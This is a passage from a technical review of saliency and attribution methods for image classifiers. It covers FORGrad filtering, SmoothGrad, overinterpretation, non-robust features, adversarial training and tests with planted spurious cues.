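The untrained network shows that grain can arise without a cue, but some of the grain in a trained network may still come from cues. Swapping in average-pooling also changes more than the gradients. It blurs the signal in the forward pass, so the altered network probably depends less on fine detail.

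The zeros in the max-pooling example are correct, because a tiny change to the 3 has no effect. They are artefacts only in the sense that they mislead about larger changes, such as raising the 3 to 9.

### Choosing the cut-off

FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets every frequency above a cut-off to zero, and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient in place of the original. For each combination of network and attribution method, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness.

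The chosen filter can be severe. For ResNet50 and the method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. The waves left in the map are then at least 22 pixels long, so the map is roughly as coarse as a Grad-CAM heatmap.

They tested the filter on a separate set of 1,280 images:

| Method on ResNet50 | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, FORGrad | Fidelity, unfiltered | Fidelity, FORGrad |
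|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| RISE (black-box) | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. RISE still had the highest faithfulness, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad and under 1 second for the filtered plain gradient.

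Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The plain gradient rose only from 0.09 to 0.10 and integrated gradients from 0.19 to 0.21, though SmoothGrad still rose from 0.11 to 0.17. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering made integrated gradients worse, from 0.11 to 0.07.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, ran FORGrad independently and reported smaller gains on ResNet50, from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient and from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients. Their unfiltered figures are identical to their averages across four networks, so the figures before and after filtering may not be directly comparable.

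### Does a better score mean the grain was noise?

The cut-off is tuned to maximise faithfulness, which is also the main measure of success. Tuning and testing on separate images rules out a filter that only fits the tuning images, but any quirk of the measure will influence both the tuning and the result. The options also include no filter, so a tuned filter should rarely do much worse than none.

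Insertion scores may favour smooth maps. In a second run, with random noise as the blank image, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. A smooth map adds pixels back in patches, and a classifier probably recognises a patch of fur more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. Filtering could therefore raise the insertion score even if the grain it removed was accurate.

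Muzellec and colleagues checked whether the measure favours smoothness itself. A random blob scored −0.018 and the same pixels scattered at random scored 0.041, so smoothness alone doesn't raise the score. But a random blob often misses the object, so the control doesn't cover the relevant case, where filtering turns scattered pixels on the object into patches on it.

The fidelity measure doesn't settle the question either. It tests whether setting random groups of pixels to a fixed value lowers the classifier's score more when the map gave those pixels more importance. Filtering the maps hardly changed their fidelity. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure towards fine-grained maps. Their control supports this explanation, since meaningless scattered pixels scored 0.31 and a meaningless blob scored 0.14.

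A gradient predicts how the classifier's output will change when the image changes slightly. Their best evidence comes from comparing these predictions with the actual outputs, a test that doesn't involve maps. A heavily filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one, while replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values did much worse. For the changes they tried, then, the low frequencies contained most of the useful information.

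The scope of this result depends on those changes, which the paper describes only as "different values of ε". The high frequencies of the gradient can't affect the prediction when a change is smooth, such as a gradual brightening of the sky, whatever they encode, but they can determine nearly all of it when the change is a fine pattern that the classifier has learned.

In the earlier worked example, a shift of one grey level raised the linear classifier's score by 5.9, which the full gradient predicts exactly. A filter that keeps waves of up to 10 cycles across the image leaves about 317 of the 50,176 frequencies in each colour channel, or 0.6%. If the signs of the classifier's weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, the filtered gradient predicts a rise of only about 0.04. The map would show a few faint, meaningless blobs, even though the classifier still used the cue.

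Tuning offers some protection, because FORGrad leaves the gradient unfiltered if filtering doesn't improve the score. But it uses one cut-off for all images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 1,280 images contains about one per class, and a fine cue that the network uses for only one class would barely affect the choice of cut-off. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports cues of this kind in a ResNet50, which relied on particular sets of frequencies for the classes "airliner" and "container ship". And if the cue covers the whole image, the deletion test may give the reverse of the correct result, as it did for Wang and colleagues' fake faces.

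### Grain as a record of the network

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that grain reflects the network's actual behavior. They trained small convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear step after each layer. The standard choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and has a sharp corner at zero. Their alternative rounds off this corner.

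The measure of grain was a map's average spatial frequency. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient scored 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the smooth one. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's score only to 0.286. Changing the network therefore removed more grain than smoothing the map did, and it left no mismatch between the map and the model. (Adversarial training also gives cleaner gradients, as a later section describes.) The smooth networks were less accurate when fully trained, and the main comparison used networks stopped at 60% accuracy, so the result may not carry over to strong classifiers.

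This result is compatible with the pooling account. ReLU and max-pooling both work like switches, so a network with many of them changes its output abruptly as pixel values change. Mehrpanah and colleagues include this abruptness in what they call reliance on high-frequency information, but an untrained network has it too, and it is different from having learned that a fine texture indicates a class.

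They also measure a smoothed map's unfaithfulness by how much its grain differs from the plain gradient's, so any method that removes grain counts as unfaithful, even if it removes only noise. FORGrad's evaluation has the opposite problem, because its measure may give better scores for removing real grain.

### What SmoothGrad averages

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many copies of the image, each with added noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies. FORGrad instead averages each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours in the same image.

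The difference matters when the cue is real. In the linear example, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad leaves the grain unchanged, while FORGrad erases nearly all of it. VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies between copies, so its map would be blank. In a deep network, SmoothGrad is less likely to preserve the cue, because 10% noise can hide a pattern one grey level deep, and the network may then stop responding to it in the noisy copies.

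The noise level also affects what a map shows. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat the classifier's output as a curve that rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient amplifies the quick wiggles in that curve, and adding noise damps them. For the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, a wiggle of frequency ω gets the weight

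ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

where σ is the noise level. The weight is largest at ω = 1/(2√2·πσ), so doubling the noise halves the frequency that dominates the map. They prove that two noise levels can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. A user who picks the level that gives the most sensible-looking map is choosing for plausibility.

### Gradient noise in transformers

Transformers produce grain of their own. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace it partly to the way a transformer layer works. The layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input, such as attention weights. In one dimension this is f(x) = w(x)·x, and its derivative is

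f′(x) = w(x) + w′(x)·x

The first term is the weight the layer applied. The second term depends on how the weight would change with the input, and it can be far larger. If w(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x), the weight near x = 1 stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the second term swings between about −10 and 10.

DAVE drops the second term. It then rotates the image slightly, computes the map, rotates the map back, and averages over 50 such copies with a little noise added. Grid patterns from the division into patches don't rotate with the image, so they end up at different angles when the maps are rotated back, and averaging blurs them.

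On the transformer DeiT-III, DAVE scored 65.8% on a test of whether a map points to the right object, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. On a plain vision transformer, DAVE led by 1.8 points on this test but trailed by 2.2 points on a second location test. Both tests assume that the evidence lies on the object. Rotating an image recalculates its pixels, which would disrupt a compression trace like the one in the review photographs. A detector that used such a trace might therefore get a clean DAVE map that shows no sign of the trace.

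### A test with a known fine-grained cue

No published study appears to test FORGrad on a classifier known to depend on a fine-grained cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, where they tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and three other methods. They gave bird photographs random labels, then altered the images of one class, for example by replacing some pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours. Only the alteration predicted the label, so a classifier with over 95% accuracy must have used it. An accurate map should therefore assign nearly all importance to the altered region.

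No method achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, and none of the methods reliably found the faint ones.

Their design would need two changes to test FORGrad. The first is to add a control classifier trained on images without the cue. *Feature salience* (2026) found that a watermark stood out in the maps of five methods even when the classifier had been trained on images without watermarks, so a highlighted pattern is weak evidence by itself that the classifier uses it. The second is to use a cue whose fineness the experimenter can set, such as alternate rows one or two grey levels lighter and darker.

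One classifier would train on random labels with the rows in only one class. The control would train on the same photographs with the rows equally common in both classes and a large visible mark as the real cue. Erasing the rows should reduce the first classifier's accuracy to chance and not affect the second's. The experimenter would compare their maps with and without FORGrad, using both the cut-off from an ordinary ImageNet network and one tuned on the classifier itself. If the unfiltered maps distinguish the two classifiers and the filtered maps don't, the filter has hidden a real cue.

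That outcome is likely when the rows are too fine to pass the cut-off. The gradient would probably alternate in sign from row to row, and a low-pass filter averages such values to nearly zero. This could happen even if the rows filled only one corner, which a coarse map could in principle mark. Taking absolute values before filtering would keep the location, but Muzellec and colleagues got better faithfulness scores by filtering first. SmoothGrad scored 0.37 that way, compared with 0.32 when they filtered the finished map.

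## Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

A filter like FORGrad can remove a fine-detail cue from an explanation map even though the classifier still uses it. This matters because some patterns that look like nonsense to people are real regularities in the data, not quirks of a single network, and they help networks classify new images correctly. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on these patterns would also have to look like nonsense to people.

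### Deciding from 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say that a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They look for overinterpretation with sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a threshold, such as 99%, when every other pixel has the dataset's average colour.

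The search starts with the whole image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the probability least. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold, because the pixels masked last matter most. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels, this takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier. An ImageNet photograph at Inception v3's resolution would take about 4 billion, so for ImageNet Carter and colleagues rank the pixels by gradient and mask many at a time.

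On CIFAR-10, subsets that kept the probability at 99% averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every image and measured accuracy. The network in the table is a ResNet18.

| Who classified the images | Full images | 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
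| New networks trained on 5% images | – | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | – |

Chance accuracy is 10%. Four participants each classified 100 of the masked images without seeing any training examples, so people might improve with practice. But the network in the first row had not been trained on masked images either, and it was on average slightly more confident about them than about the originals.

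### Unmodified pixels, but a selected set

An adversarial mask makes faint changes to an image, but the remaining pixels here keep their original colours, so mask artefacts can't be the whole explanation. The best evidence is the 51.3% accuracy in the last column. Random positions carry no information about the class, and these networks had trained on masked images, so they must have got their accuracy from the pixels' colours.

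The 95.0% is weaker evidence than it looks because the search chose those pixels to support the first network's answer. Their positions may therefore reveal that answer, as in the selector methods that Jethani and colleagues studied. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the new networks again matched the first one almost exactly (75.3% and 75.1%), as they would if they were decoding its answers from the pixel positions.

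Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns aren't specific to one network, because pixel subsets found with one type of network could be used to train another type. But a new network could also learn from the subsets if they were only a code for the class. Other networks that had trained on full images classified the subsets with only 26% to 29% accuracy, so most subsets that were enough for the first network were evidently not enough for the others.

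A fixed filter avoids this problem because it treats every image the same way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, removed everything from ImageNet photographs except one narrow band of spatial frequencies, then trained a new network on the result. Accuracy was above 50% for each of the eight bands they tried, compared with about 73% for nearly unfiltered images. Even a band of fine detail, from 90 to 105 cycles across the image, gave 56.2%. They describe such pictures as hard for people to recognise, but they show examples rather than test viewers. A network trained on normal photographs scored only 0.2% on the same band, so it could not classify images from that band alone, even though the band contains useful information.

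### The borders of ImageNet photographs

Carter and colleagues found that Inception v3 could reach 90% confidence from an average of 9% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels. These pixels clustered along the borders, away from the object. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. New networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the original network on full images, although the pixels' positions may again have helped.

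Part of the border pattern may come from the search. The faster, gradient-based search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower search produced a different pattern. One network's subsets did cluster at the bottom edge under the slower search, because of how that search broke ties. Both searches return subsets that are sufficient, but an image can have many such subsets. Finding one in the sky shows that the network can recognise a traffic light scene without the traffic light, but not that it ignores the traffic light when it is there.

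The size of the subset is itself useful because it was consistently smaller for images that a network misclassified, even though lower confidence would normally require more pixels. Averaging several networks and randomly dropping 20% of the input pixels each increased the size. For ResNet18, dropping pixels lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on normal images and raised it by about five on corrupted ones.

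### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a more general account of patterns that work for networks but not for people. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

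E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

The linear classifier from the first worked example shows the difference. Suppose every image in one class carries the classifier's one-level pattern and every image in the other carries the reverse. The weighted sum is then +5.9 in the first class and −5.9 in the second, if nothing else affects it. Scaled to +1 and −1, this sum is a feature that predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who may change each value by two grey levels can reverse the pattern, which changes the average from +1 to −1. For a feature that measures the brightness of a patch that is white in one class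 and black in the other, the same attack lowers the average only from 1 to 0.98.

The definition of a robust feature doesn't refer to people. Researchers choose the permitted changes as a rough stand-in for what viewers wouldn't notice. They usually allow the same amount of change everywhere in the image, although grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. A robust feature can also be spurious, such as when a classifier uses the bamboo in the background to identify a panda.

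### Two artificial training sets

To show that both kinds of feature exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10.

The first dataset was meant to contain only robust features. The researchers took a network already trained to resist attacks and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for each training image. Then they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activity. They gave the new image the label of the image it imitated. The attack in the table may change each colour value by about one grey level on average.

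| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary training, robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Training to resist attacks, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Ordinary training on the robust images gave a fairly resistant network, so much of the usual weakness must come from the data.

The second training set looks completely mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image's pixel values by about two grey levels, just enough to make an ordinary network assign the image to another class, and used that class as the label. A picture that people recognise as a dog might carry the label "cat". The researchers then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

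With wrong labels chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. Some of this may come from faint traces of visible features, because the same procedure with a resistant network gave 25.2%. A stricter version gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every normal photograph wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 5.8% when the changes came from the resistant network. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, an ordinary network's changes gave 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels.

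The stricter version is strong evidence that tiny patterns can carry information about the class, since nothing else in the training set could have taught the networks the correct answers. The result doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns when the visible evidence points to the same class. Not every adversarial image depends on them, either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit predictive features from those that exploit "bugs", which are irregular blind spots of a single network.

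### Artefacts or real patterns?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether these features are predictive properties of the data that people can't perceive or artefacts of how the data came about. A network that uses such properties may detect something people miss, whereas relying on artefacts is a mistake. Buckner argues that researchers urgently need a systematic theory of artefacts to tell the two apart.

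High test accuracy can't show whether a network relies on an artefact if the test images share that artefact, as they did with the file formats of the review photographs. Data from a different source is a better test. Ilyas and colleagues tried CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and the two networks trained on wrong labels scored 55% and 44%, so the features aren't limited to the original test images. But the new images came from the same collection of tiny web pictures, so they would also contain any traces left by the shared processing.

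Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, propose that a really useful feature should also help with kinds of learning other than classification. They tested contrastive learning, where a network learns to match altered copies of an image, and two methods that learn by restoring damaged images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained by ordinary classification on non-robust images kept 65% of the accuracy it would have had with natural images. With contrastive learning, a network kept 7% when trained on non-robust images and 78% when trained on robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one way of learning.

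However, they had extracted those features from classifiers, so it isn't surprising that classifiers used them best. It would be fairer to extract features from the other kinds of network and test them in the same way. The result wouldn't change what an explanation has to report, because a shortcut that only classifiers use is still part of how a classifier decides. Using a stronger attack, Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust images were less resistant than Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

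### Do people notice adversarial changes?

The word "imperceptible" overstates the difference between what people and machines can detect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, added a stage that imitates early human vision to several networks, then made perturbations that fooled those networks at once. The perturbations also influenced how people classified the images when they saw them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that people are influenced by subtle perturbations that a viewer might dismiss as a harmless flaw in the image.

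Other results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can often work out which label a machine gave to a strange or altered picture. The changes to its altered digits were easy to see because they affected up to 14% of the pixels. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, made easier by a short list of possible answers. Controlling for these factors reduced agreement to near chance.

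The two sets of findings are compatible. A perturbation can make people slightly more likely to choose "cat" over "dog" even if they don't see a cat and can't say what influenced their choice. A small bias in a forced choice doesn't show that people can recognise the pattern, and a viewer of an explanation has to recognise the pattern to judge whether it is a good reason for the classification.

### What this means for explanations

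Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Methods that clean up explanations using assumptions about what a good one looks like hide features that the network uses. Those human assumptions have to be built into training instead, so that they change the network and not only its explanation. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars later based their human perceptibility principle on much the same idea.

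Carter and colleagues similarly warn that if a network relies only on scattered, meaningless pixels, a method biased toward sensible-looking regions may convince users that the network works as intended. A faithful method should output those scattered pixels.

The conclusion holds for explanations that highlight pixels, but it is too strong for explanations in general. A plot of the frequency spectrum made the StyleGAN trace visible, and a sentence such as "the score drops by half when fine grain is removed" is faithful and easy to understand. Viewers still can't see the pattern in the photograph, but they can learn from either explanation that the network depends on it.

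### Adversarial training

The main way to make a network give up non-robust features is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

For each batch of images, the inner step attacks the current network. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back within the limit, and repeats. Ilyas and colleagues did this seven times for each batch. The outer step then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly, and the attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

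In a linear classifier, changing every value by up to ε can move the score towards the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the one-level pattern and a black or white patch of 16 × 16 pixels both predict the class, and a classifier can get a score of ±5.9 from either. An attack that changes each value by up to two levels moves the score by 11.8 if the classifier uses the pattern, which reverses the answer, but by only 0.09 if it uses the patch, which needs far less total weight. Adversarial training therefore favours the patch, and the gradient map, which shows the weights, changes from a uniform square to a clear outline of the patch.

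Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer. They study an objective close to adversarial training as the dataset and network grow and the permitted change to the input shrinks towards zero. In this limit, the objective selects, among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average sum of absolute gradients. Penalising absolute gradients tends to push many of them to zero, so the map has fewer highlighted pixels. This explains why the maps are sparse, but not why the remaining pixels should make sense to people.

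Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, roughly doubling the number of mistakes. It also doesn't remove all the features that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong ImageNet classifiers, including an adversarially trained Swin-L network. That network scored 79.7% on normal images and 62.3% under an attack that changed each pixel value by at most four grey levels. Changes that small could turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about one image in six.

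### Gradient maps that highlight an empty block

An ordinary network's gradient map can look wrong for reasons other than invisible features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) showed this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset where they knew what the network had to use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with lines through it. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half.

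Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both the square and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this problem feature leakage. The network remains sensitive to the place where the square is because the digit appears there in other images. When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' maps were correct. They also prove, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, that training can lead to a classifier whose gradient is equally large at every place where the digit could appear.

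A test on real photographs kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained a new network on each version. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever less than 40% of the image was kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The choice of pixels can reveal the class in this test too, so the two-block experiment is more reliable.

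A strange gradient map of an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a hidden cue. Adversarial training may improve a map by removing hidden cues or by reducing leakage, and a cleaner map doesn't show which happened.

### Which networks have readable gradients?

A network has perceptually aligned gradients when its gradient maps resemble things that people recognise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the effect using the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that realistic images form among all possible arrays of pixels. Most arrays look like static. A small change to an image can move it along the surface, to another realistic image, or off the surface, towards static.

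They call a network off-manifold robust if it reacts much less to changes off the surface than to small changes in general. They prove that, for very small random changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies mostly along the surface. Suppose the gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface and one of length 1 at right angles to it. The component off the surface then accounts for 1² / (3² + 1²), or 10%, of both the gradient's squared length and the network's average squared response to very small random noise.

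Adversarial training doesn't treat the two directions differently, so why would it produce this? Srinivas and colleagues argue that becoming less sensitive along the surface makes it harder to tell the classes apart, while becoming less sensitive off the surface costs almost nothing. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks went through three stages:

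- **Weak robustness:** the network is accurate but reacts strongly to changes off the surface, and its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** the network is accurate and mostly ignores changes off the surface, and its gradients look meaningful. The name refers to the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for the data.
- **Excessive robustness:** the network also stops responding to changes along the surface, and both its accuracy and the quality of its gradients fall.

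The same pattern appeared with three methods of robust training, so it isn't specific to adversarial attacks. One of these methods averages the network's output over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad does the same with gradients, so a SmoothGrad map is effectively the gradient of a smoothed network. The map may be accurate for the smoothed network but misleading about the original network, which is the one in use.

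Srinivas and colleagues scored alignment without human raters by comparing each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical. A third network measured the visual similarity of the two. This is a reasonable substitute for human judgment when the images show natural objects, but it measures closeness to the data rather than to human vision.

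In this theory, the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights whatever distinguishes the classes and ignores what they share, such as a background equally common in both. Srinivas and colleagues assume that people will understand such a map. That is plausible for cats and dogs, but in a set of real and generated faces, a faint trace left by the generator also distinguishes the classes. The best possible classifier would use that trace, and its gradient would highlight it. Adversarial training would probably suppress the trace because it is faint, but losing such useful evidence would make generated faces harder to detect.

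Networks can also be designed to have readable gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. With a suitable training loss, their gradients point from an image towards a similar image of another class, which shows what would have to change. But readable gradients also reduce privacy. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), attackers used a network's gradients to reconstruct the faces it had learned, and the gradients of adversarially trained networks outlined the eyes, nose and mouth.

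### A readable map of a classifier that still sees differently

Even a network with readable gradients may not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". They made 1,008 pictures using pairs drawn from four classifiers and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's answers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

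The design guarantees most of that first result. The two classifiers always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each participant's choice, and the average over all four had to be 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a better measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher, because the pictures were difficult cases for this kind of network.

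*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without human participants. It compares the main kinds of variation among natural images with those among images that a network assigns to a given class. The two matched about as well as expected by chance for ordinary networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

Carter and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could classify confidently from a small set of pixels that looked meaningless. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes across many pixels, so the network can still rely on a sparse set of strongly coloured ones. It can also still rely on background cues, such as the bamboo behind the panda. The gradient map would then be readable, but the viewer would still have to notice that it highlights the plant rather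 than the animal.

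## Spurious training cues that users fail to notice

Viewers are more likely to notice that a map highlights the bamboo rather than the panda if they already suspect that the classifier relies on the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this suspicion matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in training images, measured whether explanations revealed them, and asked 200 people to judge a classifier using those explanations.

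### Planting a cue

When researchers plant a cue, as Zhou and colleagues did in their bird-photograph tests, they know what a correct explanation should show if the classifier has learned to use the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, only images in the "pre-puberty" group had the tag.

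To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that it had placed in other classes, added the cue, and measured the fraction that switched to the cue's class. If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, the score is 0.90. They called a classifier spurious (here, "flawed") if it scored above 0.85 for a cue. They called it normal (here, "sound") if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues, and used these classifiers as controls.

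They describe the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, but report no test of what viewers could see. Many ordinary photographs have a blurred background, so people may well see the blur without thinking of it as a cue.

### When the user suspects the cue

The study covered three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

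The second was TCAV, which measures how much a classifier relies on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images with and without the concept. A linear model learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one of the classifier's hidden layers, which gives a direction that corresponds to the concept. TCAV checks whether moving the activations in that direction raises the class score.

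The third kind, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the classifier's error on a given test image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays and lists guided backpropagation (GBP) separately from the other three methods.

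| Maps compared | Tag | Tag, GBP | Blur | Blur, GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier and a map of the cue alone (cue present) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and sound classifiers (cue present) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| Flawed and sound classifiers (cue absent) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |

The first row covers a user who suspects the cue and looks at an image that contains it. The maps matched the tag and the stripes fairly well, but hardly matched the blur.

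The blur result is less certain than it looks, because the reference map marks the whole blurred background and a classifier may need only a small part of it to detect the blur. An explanation that correctly marked only that part would score badly. An appendix table also appears to report the same comparison with much higher scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, with no reason given for the difference.

The tag may also be highlighted when the classifier doesn't use it, as the watermark was in *Feature salience*. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.71 for the flawed classifier and 0.76 for the sound one. Part of this similarity may come from the measure, since two mostly dark pictures resemble each other even if their bright spots differ. But the second row of the table also shows moderate similarity between the two classifiers' maps, so a user who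 saw the tag highlighted could easily raise a false alarm.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms. It also missed the blur. Influence functions returned more training images with a given cue when the test image contained that cue, even when the cue was the blur. The user still had to choose the right test image and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

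### When the user has no suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and sound classifiers on images without the cue, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. If the two maps look alike, the user can't detect the flaw from them. They conclude that the maps fail this test, but the numbers in the last row are ambiguous. By their own guideline, the similarity was weak for every method except guided backpropagation, so those methods' maps did differ.

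However, two classifiers that don't rely on spurious cues might differ just as much if they came from separate training runs, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. A user with only one classifier also has nothing to compare its maps with. The conclusion is therefore probably right, but the similarity scores don't establish it.

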